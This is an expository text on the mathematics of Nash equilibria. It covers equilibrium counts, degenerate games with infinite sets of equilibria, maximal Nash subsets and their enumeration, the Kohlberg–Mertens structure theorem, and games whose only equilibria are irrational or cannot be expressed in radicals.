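If the supports are small, some strategy outside them usually does better, and if they are large, the equations rarely have positive solutions. In large games, most of the equilibria counted in the average have supports that contain about 32 per cent of each player's strategies. The average number of equilibria grows roughly like 1.33ⁿ, which is exponential but far below the possible 2.4ⁿ.

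The number of equilibria depends heavily on how closely the players' interests agree. In *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, Roberts studied games where both players receive the same random payoff in each cell. He drew the payoffs from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution and makes the formulas simpler. A 100 × 100 game of this kind has about 2.66 × 10¹⁶ equilibria on average, while a random zero-sum game has one.

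Having many equilibria doesn't make it hard to find one. In an n-by-n game with independent random payoffs, each of the n² cells is a pure equilibrium with probability 1/n², so there is on average one pure equilibrium at any size. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta proved in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* that a search through small supports finds an equilibrium in about n³ log log n steps with high probability, but the rare failures can be very slow. Whether some algorithm is fast on average over all random games has been open for twenty years. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues found such an algorithm for most random games whose payoffs are all 0 or 1, in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025).

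### More than two players

With three or more players, the equations are no longer linear, and several equilibria can have the same supports. In 1997, McKelvey and McLennan determined the maximum number of totally mixed equilibria, in which every player uses every strategy, that a generic game can have.

Take three players with two strategies each, who play their first strategies with probabilities p, q and r. Player 1 is indifferent when a certain polynomial in q and r is zero, and we can choose the payoffs so that this polynomial is (q − a)(r − b). We can also make player 2's condition (p − c)(r − d) = 0 and player 3's (p − e)(q − f) = 0, where a to f are different numbers between 0 and 1. Setting q = a makes player 1 indifferent. Player 3's condition then requires p = e, and player 2's requires r = d. Setting r = b instead gives p = c and q = f. So the game has two totally mixed equilibria,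 and McKelvey and McLennan's theorem shows that a generic game of this size can't have more of them.

Each solution matches every player's condition with another player's probability, using each probability once. For m players with two strategies each, the maximum number of totally mixed equilibria is therefore the number of ways to rearrange m objects so that none stays in place: 2 for three players, 9 for four, 44 for five and 265 for six. The counting is similar with more strategies, and three players with three strategies each can have at most 10.

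Games can also have equilibria in which some players play pure strategies. *Maximal number of mixed Nash equilibria in generic games* (Hertling and Vujić, 2024) studies the total number of equilibria when each player has two strategies. Raimundas Vidunas derived an upper bound on this total by considering every group of players that could play pure strategies and counting the most totally mixed equilibria the other players could have among themselves. Hertling and Vujić constructed games with more than half as many equilibria as this bound allows.

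| Players | Equilibria constructed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 37 | 65 |
| 5 | 185 | 326 |

The constructed numbers are conjectured to be the true maxima, and for two players this is certain. The construction is difficult because equilibria with different supports have to exist in the same game, while the upper bound treats each support separately.

### The length of a complete list

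A complete list of equilibria can be exponentially longer than the description of the game. The coordination game with 20 strategies per player has 800 payoffs, each 0 or 1, and 1,048,575 equilibria. Adding one strategy per player roughly doubles the number of equilibria, while the number of payoffs grows only quadratically. So no algorithm can list all equilibria of every bimatrix game in polynomial time.

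The payoff table itself grows exponentially with the number of players, so the number of equilibria is less extreme relative to the table's size when there are many players. Ten players with two strategies each have 10,240 payoffs, and Hertling and Vujić's construction gives 5,599,531 equilibria. As players are added, the number of equilibria grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, but not exponentially in that size.

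Ickstadt and colleagues attach a "health warning" to the games built from cyclic polytopes. The payoffs come from powers of t, so they differ enormously in size, yet all of them must be very accurate. Rounding them can change which facets meet at a vertex, and the game then no longer has the predicted number of equilibria. Experiments in low dimensions suggest that the number of digits needed grows in proportion to the dimension, even with a better-behaved curve built from sines and cosines. Such games are unlikely to arise in practice and make poor test cases for software that rounds. The same caution applies to the games on which the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps, because they use the same polytopes. The list of equilibria can be exponentially long even without such precision, since the coordination game's payoffs are only zeros and ones.

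## Two games with infinitely many equilibria and a finite description

Changing one payoff gives the three-by-two game with three equilibria infinitely many. Suppose the column player gets 3 instead of 2 where row 1 meets column 5:

| | **4** | **5** |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **2** | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |
| **3** | 0, 3 | 6, 1 |

Row 1 now gives each player 3 whatever the column player does, so every mixture of the columns is a best response to it. The row player's payoffs have not changed, so row 1 is still a best response to every strategy that plays column 5 with probability at most 1/3. Row 1 therefore forms an equilibrium with every such strategy. These equilibria make up a line segment from y = (1, 0), where the column player always plays column 4, to y = (2/3, 1/3).

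The game is degenerate because row 1, a single pure strategy, has two pure best responses. We can no longer skip supports of unequal size, but we can settle the remaining cases using the column player's gain from playing column 4 instead of column 5, which is 2x₃ − 4x₂. If the row player uses row 2 but not row 3, the column player must choose column 5, and the only best response to that is row 3. If the row player uses row 3 but not row 2, the column player must choose column 4, and the only best response to that is row 1. Neither case gives an equilibrium. If the row player uses both rows, we get the same equilibrium as in the original game, x = (0, 1/3, 2/3), y = (1/3, 2/3), which is the only one outside the segment.

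### How the segment disappears

Write t for the changed payoff, which was 2 in the original game. As long as t is below 3, the game has a pure equilibrium in row 1 and column 4, and another equilibrium with

x = (4/(7 − t), (3 − t)/(7 − t), 0), y = (2/3, 1/3).

As t rises towards 3, this mixed equilibrium moves towards row 1. At t = 3 it reaches one end of the segment, whose other end is the pure equilibrium. If t exceeds 3 by any amount, column 5 becomes the only best response to row 1, and the row player would answer it with row 3. The whole segment disappears, and only the equilibrium that mixes rows 2 and 3 remains.

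The index explains why this can happen. A component is a maximal connected piece of the set of equilibria, here the segment or the isolated point. To find its index, we change the payoffs slightly so that the game becomes nondegenerate, then add up the indices of the equilibria near the component. Every sufficiently small change gives the same total. With t just below 3, the pure equilibrium has index +1 and the one that mixes rows 1 and 2 has index −1, so the segment has index 0. With t just above 3, there are no equilibria near the segment, so the sum is again 0. The isolated point has index +1, so the indices of the two components sum to +1, as the indices of the equilibria do in any nondegenerate game.

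A single point can have index 0 too. In the two-by-two game where both players get 1 for choosing the first row and column and 0 otherwise, both players choosing their second strategy is an equilibrium. If we lower their payoffs there slightly, it disappears. If we raise them slightly, it remains a pure equilibrium and has index +1, but a mixed equilibrium with index −1 appears beside it. The original degenerate equilibrium therefore has index 0, which is how the game can have exactly two equilibria.

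### Plans for moves that never happen

The changed table describes a game with successive moves. The row player first decides whether to stop by choosing row 1, which gives both players 3. If the row player goes on, the row player chooses row 2 or 3 while the column player simultaneously chooses column 4 or 5. The column player's strategy is a plan for this second stage. If the row player stops, the plan doesn't affect the column player's payoff, so every plan is optimal. Stopping is optimal for the row player as long as the plan makes going on no better than stopping, and infinitely many plans meet this condition.

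If the row player goes on, the remaining two-by-two game has only one equilibrium, in which the row player expects 4. A row player who counts on that equilibrium won't stop for 3. Reinhard Selten's subgame perfection rules out the whole segment, because it requires the players' plans to form an equilibrium in every later part of the game, whether or not play gets there.

A game with this sequence of moves has five possible endings and therefore ten payoffs, while a three-by-two table has twelve. Tables that come from such games satisfy two equations, because both cells of row 1 must contain the same pair of payoffs. These tables have measure zero among all three-by-two tables, but the segment is ordinary among games with this sequence of moves. If stopping gives the row player 3.1 instead of 3, the segment becomes a little longer, and changing what the column player gets from stopping has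 no effect on it. Raising t alone is impossible because it would give one ending two different payoffs for the same player.

Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter (2018), in *Generic finiteness of equilibrium distributions for bimatrix outcome game forms*, recall that several authors proved between 1971 and 1973 that a generic payoff table has finitely many equilibria. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson proved that the equilibria of a generic sequential game produce only finitely many probability distributions over the endings. The example has two such distributions. Every equilibrium on the segment leads to stopping with probability 1, and the isolated equilibrium leads to the other four endings with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9.

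This can fail if several endings lead to the same outcome, for example the election of the same candidate, because the payoffs at those endings cannot vary independently. In 2001 Srihari Govindan and Andrew McLennan found a game with three players and six outcomes in which a continuum of equilibrium distributions over outcomes persists when the players' valuations of the outcomes change slightly. A later example needs only two players and four outcomes. With two outcomes, or with two players and three outcomes, the number of distributions is generically finite. It is not known which other cases are finite. For two players, Litan and colleagues give a test, based on the ranks of two matrices, for the equilibria in which both players use all their strategies.

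### A closed loop of equilibria

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published a game in 1986 whose equilibria form a loop:

| | **4** | **5** | **6** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game is symmetric, with rows 1, 2 and 3 corresponding to columns 4, 5 and 6. If the column player plays strategy y, the three rows give the row player payoffs of y₄ − y₆, −y₄ − y₆ and y₄ − 2y₆. Row 1 is therefore always a best response. Row 2 is a best response only if y₄ = 0, and row 3 only if y₆ = 0. By symmetry, column 4 is always a best response, column 5 only if x₁ = 0, and column 6 only if x₃ = 0.

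A pair (x, y) is thus an equilibrium exactly when

x₁y₅ = 0, x₂y₄ = 0 and x₃y₆ = 0.

Row 1 rules out column 5, row 2 rules out column 4, and row 3 rules out column 6. If the row player used all three rows, the column player would have no column left. If the row player uses two rows, in any proportions, the column player must use the one remaining column. If the row player uses one row, the column player can mix the two remaining columns in any proportions.

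This gives six segments. In the table below, s runs from 0 to 1 on each segment, and the last two columns show that every strategy in use is a best response.

| Row player | Column player | Rows 1, 2, 3 earn | Columns 4, 5, 6 earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − s, 0, s) | 1 − 2s, −1, 1 − 3s | 1, −1, 1 |
| (1 − s, s, 0) | 6 | −1, −1, −2 | 1 − s, s − 1, 1 − s |
| 2 | (0, s, 1 − s) | s − 1, s − 1, 2s − 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
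| (0, 1 − s, s) | 5 | 0, 0, 0 | −s, −s, −2s |
| 3 | (s, 1 − s, 0) | s, −s, s | −1, −1, −2 |
| (s, 0, 1 − s) | 4 | 1, −1, 1 | 2s − 1, −1, 3s − 2 |

The segments join end to end at the cells (1, 4), (1, 6), (2, 6), (2, 5), (3, 5) and (3, 4), and the last segment returns to (1, 4). The equilibria therefore form a closed loop with six straight sides and no equilibria inside it.

Payoffs vary around the loop. Both players get 1 at (1, 4). At (1, 6), the column player still gets 1, but the row player gets −1. On every side of the loop, the player who mixes is indifferent, and the mixture changes only the opponent's payoff.

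### Maximal Nash subsets

Both games have infinitely many equilibria, but a finite list of corners describes them completely. The equilibria of every bimatrix game can be described this way. A Nash subset is a set X × Y, where X contains strategies of the row player, Y contains strategies of the column player, and every strategy in X forms an equilibrium with every strategy in Y. It is maximal if no larger Nash subset contains it. Nash called such sets sub-solutions.

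Building on work by Olvi Mangasarian in 1964, H. M. Winkels (1979) and M. J. M. Jansen (1981) proved that the set of equilibria of any bimatrix game is a union of finitely many maximal Nash subsets. Each subset is a product X × Y of two polytopes. Any vertex of X paired with any vertex of Y is an extreme equilibrium, meaning one that corresponds to a pair of vertices of the best-response polytopes.

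Von Stengel presents the proof in terms of labels and faces. Let (x, y) be an equilibrium, rescaled to a point of the polytope P and a point of the polytope Q. Between them, x and y have every label. Each label turns one of the inequalities into an equation, so the points of P that have at least the labels of x form a face of P, and the points of Q that have at least the labels of y form a face of Q. Any point of one face and any point of the other also have every label between them, so they form an equilibrium. Each face is the convex hull of its vertices, which are also vertices of P or Q. The equilibrium (x, y) therefore lies in the product of the two faces, and any vertex of one face forms an extreme equilibrium with any vertex of the other. P and Q have only finitely many faces, so there are only finitely many such products, and the largest ones are the maximal Nash subsets. Rescaling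 the points to probabilities keeps straight lines straight, so the corresponding sets of mixed strategies are also polytopes.

In the changed three-by-two game, P is a pyramid with a four-sided base instead of a prism, because the edge between the vertices for row 1 and for the mixture of rows 1 and 2 has shrunk to a point. That point, (1/3, 0, 0), is the tip of the pyramid. It has the four labels 2, 3, 4 and 5, one more than a vertex would have in a nondegenerate game. It lacks only label 1, which every point on one edge of the pentagon Q has, so pairing the tip with the points on that edge gives the segment of equilibria.

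Maximal Nash subsets can overlap, as in an example by von Stengel:

| | **left** | **right** |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Top forms an equilibrium with every mixture of the columns, and right forms an equilibrium with every mixture of the rows. These two segments meet at (top, right), so they belong to one component, which bends there. Strategies from different segments need not form an equilibrium together. For example, (bottom, right) and (top, left) are equilibria, but (bottom, left) is not.

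Simplifying this game by deleting weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, removes equilibria, and the order of deletion determines which ones. Bottom and left are both weakly dominated. Deleting bottom first leaves only the equilibria with top, and deleting left first leaves only those with right. Either way, one of the two segments is lost except for the point where they meet.

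### From extreme equilibria to the whole set

We can find all equilibria of a bimatrix game in three steps. The first is to list the extreme equilibria by matching vertices of P with vertices of Q that have the missing labels. For the changed three-by-two game there are three:

| Row player's strategy | Column player's strategies that match it |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) and (2/3, 1/3) |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |

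Next, we draw a graph with one point for every strategy in the list and a line between two strategies if they form an extreme equilibrium. The graph is bipartite because every line joins a strategy of the row player to one of the column player.

Finally, we look for maximal complete bipartite subgraphs. Each consists of a set U of row strategies and a set V of column strategies such that a line joins every member of U to every member of V, and no strategy can be added to either set. The mixtures of U together with the mixtures of V form a maximal Nash subset. All these pairs are equilibria because each label belongs either to every member of U or to every member of V. Otherwise, some member of U and some member of V would both lack the label, and their pair would not be an equilibrium. Mixing points that share a label preserves it, so every pair of mixtures has all the labels. The connected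 pieces of the graph correspond to the components of the set of equilibria.

In the changed three-by-two game, the graph has two pieces, which give the segment and the isolated point. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the six pure strategies are joined in a ring, which is a single piece. No two rows are joined to the same two columns, so each maximal complete bipartite subgraph consists of one strategy and its two neighbours. The six subgraphs give the six sides of the loop. Nash's game in which neither player affects their own payoff has four extreme equilibria, one for each cell. The graph joins both rows to both columns, so the whole square of mixed strategies is a single maximal Nash subset.

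lrsNash, a program that Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues (2010) present in *Enumeration of Nash equilibria for two-player games*, carries out the first step. It lists the vertices of only one polytope. For each vertex it determines which labels are missing and lists the vertices of the face of the other polytope that has them. From the tip of the pyramid, for instance, it goes straight to the two ends of the edge with label 1. It finds vertices by reverse search, which runs the pivoting steps of linear programming backwards from a starting vertex and doesn't need to store the vertices it has already visited. To find the maximal complete subgraphs, Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues use a procedure by Coenraad Bron and Joep Kerbosch, as they explain in *Enumeration of Equilibria for Bimatrix Games*. In November 2026 Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion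 in Open-Source Game Theory*, used lrsNash to describe the equilibria of a game between programs that read each other's source code, and found 21 extreme equilibria in three components.

The extreme equilibria are enough to answer some questions. In an equilibrium, the row player's payoff is the best available against y, so within a maximal Nash subset it depends only on y. It is also linear in y there, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners. The best equilibrium payoff for either player, and the highest sum of payoffs, therefore occur at extreme equilibria. Other questions require the maximal Nash subsets. For example, all four extreme equilibria of Nash's game are pure, but the game also has equilibria in which both players use both strategies.

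### What a complete description costs

Listing the vertices takes most of the time in many games. Each polytope can have up to 341,088 vertices in a 15 × 15 game and up to about 40 million in a 20 × 20 game. The online solver by Avis and colleagues, *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, accepts at most 15 rows and 15 columns.

A game with few extreme equilibria can have a great many maximal Nash subsets. Suppose two players choose from the same n strategies, and each loses 1 if their choices match and gets 0 otherwise. Any two mixed strategies whose supports do not overlap form an equilibrium, since neither player ever loses. The only other equilibrium is the one in which both players mix evenly over all n strategies. The extreme equilibria are this even mixture and the n(n − 1) pairs of different pure strategies, so there are n(n − 1) + 1 of them. Each way of dividing the strategies between the players,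 with at least one for each, gives a separate maximal Nash subset. Including the even mixture, there are 2ⁿ − 1 maximal Nash subsets.

For n = 20, this game has 381 extreme equilibria and 1,048,575 maximal Nash subsets, but only two components. Both lists describe the same set of equilibria, but only the list of extreme equilibria is short enough for an algorithm to print quickly.

*On the structure of the set of Nash equilibria of weakly nondegenerate bimatrix games* (1998) extends the upper bound on the number of equilibria in n × n games with finitely many equilibria to a class of degenerate games that satisfy a weaker condition. These games can have infinitely many equilibria, but the number of components those equilibria form is at most the bound for nondegenerate games.

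### Large games with simple payoffs

A large game can be much easier to describe if its payoff matrices have low rank. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 is the product of a 100 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 100 matrix. If the row player's payoff matrix has this form, the row player's expected payoffs depend on the column player's 100 probabilities only through two numbers, so all mixtures that produce the same two numbers are equivalent to the row player.

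Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff (2025) use this in *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games*. They take the matrix A + tB for some nonzero number t and use its singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, to construct a smaller game with k × k payoff matrices, where k is the rank of A + tB. Each player in the smaller game chooses a point in a polytope, the image of that player's original set of mixed strategies, instead of a probability distribution. The method works if A and B can be recovered exactly from the smaller matrices, so both must have low rank. It isn't enough for A + B to have low rank, as it does in the rank-1 games with exponentially many equilibria.

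When the method works, the maximal Nash subsets of the two games correspond one to one and give the same payoffs. The extreme equilibria need not correspond. In an 8 × 9 example, the original game has 16 extreme equilibria and the smaller one has 12, but both have four maximal Nash subsets.

If A and B both have rank 2, the smaller game is usually 4 × 4, however large the original is. For one 100 × 100 game, Feinstein and colleagues found four maximal Nash subsets. The possible payoff pairs form a rectangle in each of three subsets and a line segment in the fourth. For ten random 500 × 500 games of this kind, solving the smaller game on a desktop computer took about ten seconds on average.

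Converting the smaller game back into an ordinary table would lose this advantage. Feinstein and colleagues tried this with a 2 × 2 game in which each player chooses a point in an octagon. They found the game's five extreme equilibria in about 0.1 seconds. The equivalent ordinary game has a pure strategy for each of the eight corners, and finding its 148 extreme equilibria took about 20 seconds. The extra equilibria appear because different mixtures of corners can represent the same point.

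### Why some component always survives

The segment in the changed three-by-two game vanishes after a tiny change in one payoff, but this can't happen to every component of a game at once. Kohlberg and Mertens derived this from the structure theorem, which holds for any number of players.

According to the theorem, for a fixed number of players and strategies, the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria has the same shape as the set of all games, apart from bending and stretching. We can picture the set of pairs as a rubber sheet above a flat table. Each point of the table represents a game, and the points of the sheet directly above it represent that game's equilibria. The sheet may have folds and vertical parts, but it has no tears and never touches itself.

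Varying the payoff t gives an example of a fold. The path starts at t = 2 and follows the pure equilibrium as t increases to 3. There it runs along the segment while the game stays the same, then returns towards t = 2 along the equilibria that mix rows 1 and 2. The path is continuous but has no points with t > 3. The outward part has index +1 and the returning part has index −1.

For two players, the proof of the theorem takes only a few lines. Split each row of A into its average aᵢ and the deviations of its entries from that average. Given an equilibrium (x, y), replace each average by

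zᵢ = xᵢ + rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the expected payoff of row i against y. Do the same for the column player's payoffs. The result is another pair of payoff matrices of the same size, and it determines both the original game and the equilibrium. To recover them, let u be the row player's best payoff. By the best-response condition, rᵢ equals u if xᵢ is positive and is at most u otherwise, so

xᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − u).

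Only one value of u makes these numbers sum to 1, so the numbers zᵢ determine x. The column player's numbers likewise determine y. Then rᵢ = zᵢ − xᵢ, and subtracting from it the y-weighted average of row i's deviations gives aᵢ. Any numbers zᵢ are possible, and every step is continuous in both directions, so the pairs consisting of a game and one of its equilibria correspond exactly to the games.

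The same formula shows that the sheet covers the table exactly once if we count the folded-back parts as negative. For fixed deviations, zᵢ and aᵢ never differ by more than a fixed amount, so the sheet stays close to a flat copy of the table however large the averages become, and it can't fold back at its outer edge. The indices of the components of any game therefore add up to +1.

At least one component must then have a nonzero index. No small change can remove all the equilibria near such a component, because their indices must still add up to a nonzero number. In the changed three-by-two game, this component is the isolated point. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game it is the whole loop, which is the only component and so has index +1.

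After any small change to the payoffs, the game still has an equilibrium near the loop, but no single equilibrium on the loop survives every such change. Suppose the row player gets a small bonus for choosing row 1, and the column player gets one for choosing column 4. These strategies were already best responses to everything the opponent could do, and the bonuses make them the only best responses, so (1, 4) becomes the only equilibrium. Only (1, 4) could therefore survive every small change. Now suppose instead that the column player gets the bonus only at (1, 4) and the row player gets it only at (3, 4). Near (1, 4), the column player strictly prefers column 4, and the row player then strictly prefers row 3. No equilibrium remains near (1, 4), but (3, 4), which is also on the loop, is still an equilibrium.

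For reasons like this, Kohlberg and Mertens proposed treating sets of equilibria, rather than single equilibria, as the solutions of a game. Robert Wilson (1992) modified the Lemke–Howson algorithm to compute such a set, as von Stengel describes. The modified algorithm guarantees stability only against certain systematic changes, a weaker requirement than the one Kohlberg and Mertens proposed.

The shape of a component does not determine whether it survives small changes in the payoffs. In the game where both players lose 1 if their choices match, the equilibria for n = 3 also include a loop of six segments. The even mixture is a separate equilibrium with index +1, so this loop has index 0. If we arrange the three strategies in a circle and give each player a small bonus for choosing the one just before the opponent's, then at every corner of the loop one of the players wants to move to the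 next corner. The loop disappears, leaving the even mixture as the only equilibrium.

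## A three-player game whose only equilibrium is irrational

If a bimatrix game has integer payoffs, the corners that describe its equilibria have rational coordinates, because the conditions for fixed supports are linear. Degenerate games can also have irrational equilibria. In the changed three-by-two game, for instance, row 1 forms an equilibrium with the strategy that plays column 5 with probability √2/5. But as Orzech and Rinard note, every equilibrium of a bimatrix game with rational payoffs has a rational counterpart with the same supports.

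With three players, all the rational equilibria can disappear.

### How long the fractions are with two players

Cramer's rule has already given a rough limit on the length of the fractions, and an inequality by Jacques Hadamard makes it sharper. Take an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game in which both supports have size k, and let the payoffs be integers from 0 to M. Before rescaling, the row player's probabilities solve k linear equations whose coefficients are the column player's payoffs and whose right-hand sides are all 1. By Cramer's rule, the i-th unknown is Dᵢ/D. Here D is the determinant of the coefficients, and Dᵢ is the determinant after ones replace the i-th column. Dividing by the sum of the unknowns cancels D and gives the probability

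Dᵢ / (D₁ + … + Dₖ).

Hadamard's inequality states that the absolute value of a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its columns. A column of k payoffs has length at most M√k, and a column of ones has length √k, so

|Dᵢ| ≤ Mᵏ⁻¹ · kᵏᐟ².

For ten strategies per player and ten-bit payoffs, each numerator therefore has at most 107 bits and each denominator at most 110. The whole equilibrium takes at most about 2,400 bits, compared with 2,000 for the payoff table. A similar bound holds for the extreme equilibria of degenerate games, because these are also vertices of polytopes.

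An even shorter way to record an equilibrium is to give only its supports, which takes one bit per strategy, or 20 bits in the example. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) explains that anyone who has the supports can recover an equilibrium by linear programming. The supports are therefore a short certificate, meaning that others can use them to check quickly that an equilibrium of this kind exists.

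A good enough decimal approximation also determines the exact answer, because two different fractions with denominators of at most N differ by at least 1/N². For example, if we know that a probability has a denominator of at most 20 and rounds to 0.412, it must be 7/17, the column player's probability in Nash's two-by-two game. Etessami and Yannakakis describe the general method, which uses continued fractions to find the right fraction in polynomial time.

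### Three players and the square root of 13

In Orzech and Rinard's three-player game, each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and every payoff is 0, 1 or 2. The equilibria depend only on the differences between a player's payoffs from the two actions, so the table lists how much each player gains by choosing action 0 instead of action 1, for every combination of the other two players' actions.

| Actions of the other two, in player order | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
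|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's gain from action 0** | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Player 2's gain from action 0** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Player 3's gain from action 0** | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of action 0. Player 3 gains 2 if both others choose action 0, which has probability x₁x₂, and loses 1 otherwise, so the expected gain is 3x₁x₂ − 1. Averaging the other rows in the same way gives the expected gains of players 1 and 2. If all three players mix, each must be indifferent, so all three gains must be zero:

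- player 1: −x₂x₃ + 2x₂ − 1 = 0
- player 2: x₁x₃ − x₁ − 2x₃ + 1 = 0
- player 3: 3x₁x₂ − 1 = 0.

The equation for player 1 gives x₂ = 1/(2 − x₃). Substituting this into the equation for player 3 gives x₁ = (2 − x₃)/3. The equation for player 2 then becomes

(2 − x₃)(x₃ − 1)/3 = 2x₃ − 1,

which simplifies to x₃² + 3x₃ − 1 = 0. One root is negative, so

x₃ = (−3 + √13)/2 ≈ 0.303, x₁ = (7 − √13)/6 ≈ 0.566, x₂ = (7 + √13)/18 ≈ 0.589.

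Since √13 is irrational, so are all three probabilities.

We must still rule out equilibria on the boundary, where at least one player uses a pure strategy. Suppose x₁ = 0. Player 3's gain is then −1, so x₃ = 0. This makes player 2's gain 1, so x₂ = 1. But then player 1 gains 1 from action 0 and would not choose action 1.

Suppose instead that x₁ = 1. Player 2's gain is then −x₃. If x₃ were positive, player 2 would choose action 1, so player 3's gain would be −1 and x₃ would be 0, a contradiction. So x₃ = 0. This is optimal for player 3 only if 3x₂ − 1 ≤ 0, so x₂ is at most 1/3. Player 1's gain, 2x₂ − 1, is then negative, which contradicts x₁ = 1.

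Player 1 must therefore mix, which requires x₂ = 1/(2 − x₃). This number is at least 1/2, and it equals 1 only if x₃ = 1. In that case player 2's gain is −1, which contradicts x₂ = 1. So player 2 also mixes, which requires (1 − x₁)(1 − x₃) = x₃. This equation fails for x₃ = 0, because x₁ is less than 1, and for x₃ = 1. All three players must therefore mix, so the irrational equilibrium is the only one.

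Orzech and Rinard prove that every three-player game with two strategies per player and integer payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities have the form a + b√c, with a, b and c rational. If all three players mix, two of the equations usually give x₁ and x₂ as ratios of linear functions of x₃, and substituting these into the third equation makes it quadratic in x₃. If some player uses a pure strategy, the remaining conditions allow a rational solution.

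The irrationality depends on the exact payoffs. If we round the probabilities to 0.566, 0.589 and 0.303, every player's gain from action 0 is within 0.001 of zero. Changing each player's payoff for action 0 by less than 0.001 therefore gives a slightly different game in which the rounded profile is an exact equilibrium. But the original game has no rational equilibrium, so a method that must return an exact answer needs a way to write down irrational probabilities.

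### From Nash's poker game to Bubelis

Irrational equilibria appeared in the same paper as Nash's proof from Brouwer's theorem. Nash solved a simplified three-player poker game to illustrate the theory. The deck has equal numbers of high and low cards, and each hand is one card. Each player puts in two chips, then they take turns either passing or opening the betting with two more. Once someone opens, the others can call by matching the bet, and the highest hands among the bettors share the pot. If nobody bets, the players take back their chips.

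After Nash eliminated the moves that no equilibrium uses, four probabilities remained. The first player opens on a high card with probability

α = (21 − √321)/10 ≈ 0.308,

a root of 5α² − 21α + 6. If the first player passes, the second opens on a high card with probability (5 − 2α)/(5 + α) ≈ 0.826 and bluffs on a low card with probability (4α − 1)/(5 + α) ≈ 0.044. If both pass, the third player bluffs on a low card with probability (5α + 1)/4 ≈ 0.635. This is the only equilibrium. On average the third player wins 0.243 chips per round, while the first loses 0.147 and the second 0.096.

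Later examples have smaller payoff tables or more symmetry. Orzech and Rinard cite a 2014 game by Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas with payoffs from 0 to 3 and an equilibrium that contains √409. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on the player's own strategy and how many others choose each strategy. In *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014), Goldberg and Turchetta found an anonymous game with three players and two strategies whose only equilibrium has the probabilities (√241 − 7)/12, (√241 − 7)/16 and (23 − √241)/36. This settled an open question about whether anonymity rules out such cases.

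In 1979 V. Bubelis proved that every real algebraic number is some player's equilibrium payoff in a three-player game with integer payoffs and enough strategies. An algebraic number is a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. All rational numbers are algebraic, and so are √13 and the fifth root of 2, but π is not. According to Etessami and Yannakakis, a real algebraic number can also appear as the probability of a strategy, after scaling to fit it between 0 and 1. The number of strategies and the payoffs depend on the degree and coefficients of the polynomial.

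Conversely, every finite game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium in which all the probabilities are algebraic numbers. The equilibrium conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, and any such system with a real solution also has one with algebraic coordinates.

Orzech and Rinard point out that one of the players in Bubelis's construction can mix evenly over all strategies, so the theorem does not make every probability in the game irrational. They looked for games in which every player has to use a complicated probability, even when each has only two strategies.

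### Four players and no formula with roots

For four players, Orzech and Rinard found a game with payoffs 0, 1 and 2 and a unique equilibrium whose probabilities no formula with roots can express. Such a formula may combine integers by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots of any order, nested as deeply as one likes. Each probability of action 0 is a root of a polynomial of degree six:

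| Player | Probability | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5293 | 7z⁶ − 42z⁵ + 89z⁴ − 83z³ + 40z² − 10z + 1 |
| **2** | 0.8464 | 4z⁶ − 27z⁵ + 70z⁴ − 79z³ + 45z² − 13z + 1 |
| **3** | 0.5234 | 140z⁶ − 511z⁵ + 701z⁴ − 454z³ + 141z² − 19z + 1 |
| **4** | 0.3201 | 5z⁶ − 44z⁵ + 143z⁴ − 163z³ + 85z² − 21z + 2 |

The proof begins like the one for three players. A case analysis shows that all four players must mix, which gives four polynomial equations. A computer then eliminates unknowns by computing a Gröbner basis, which does for polynomial equations roughly what Gaussian elimination does for linear ones. This leaves the last polynomial in the table, which is in x₄ alone, and one equation for each other probability in terms of x₄. The polynomial has two real roots, about 0.3201 and 0.4232. The larger one would make x₃ greater than 1, so the equilibrium is unique.

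To show that no formula in radicals exists, we first check that the polynomial is not a product of two polynomials with integer coefficients and lower degree. Its value at z = 39 is 13,945,135,583, which is prime. All its roots, including the complex ones, are smaller than 34 in absolute value, so each lies more than 5 away from 39. If the polynomial did factor this way, both factors would therefore have integer values greater than 1 in absolute value at z = 39, and their product could not be prime.

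The second step uses Galois theory. The Galois group of such a polynomial consists of the permutations of its roots that preserve every polynomial equation with rational coefficients between them. The roots have a formula with radicals exactly when this group is solvable, meaning it can be built up in commutative layers. For all four polynomials, the group is S₆, which contains all 720 permutations of six objects and is not solvable, since Sₙ is not solvable for any n ≥ 5.

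Orzech and Rinard give a five-player game of the same kind, with polynomials of degree 26 whose Galois group is S₂₆. The polynomial for player 5 has five roots between 0 and 1, but four of them would give another player a probability outside that range.

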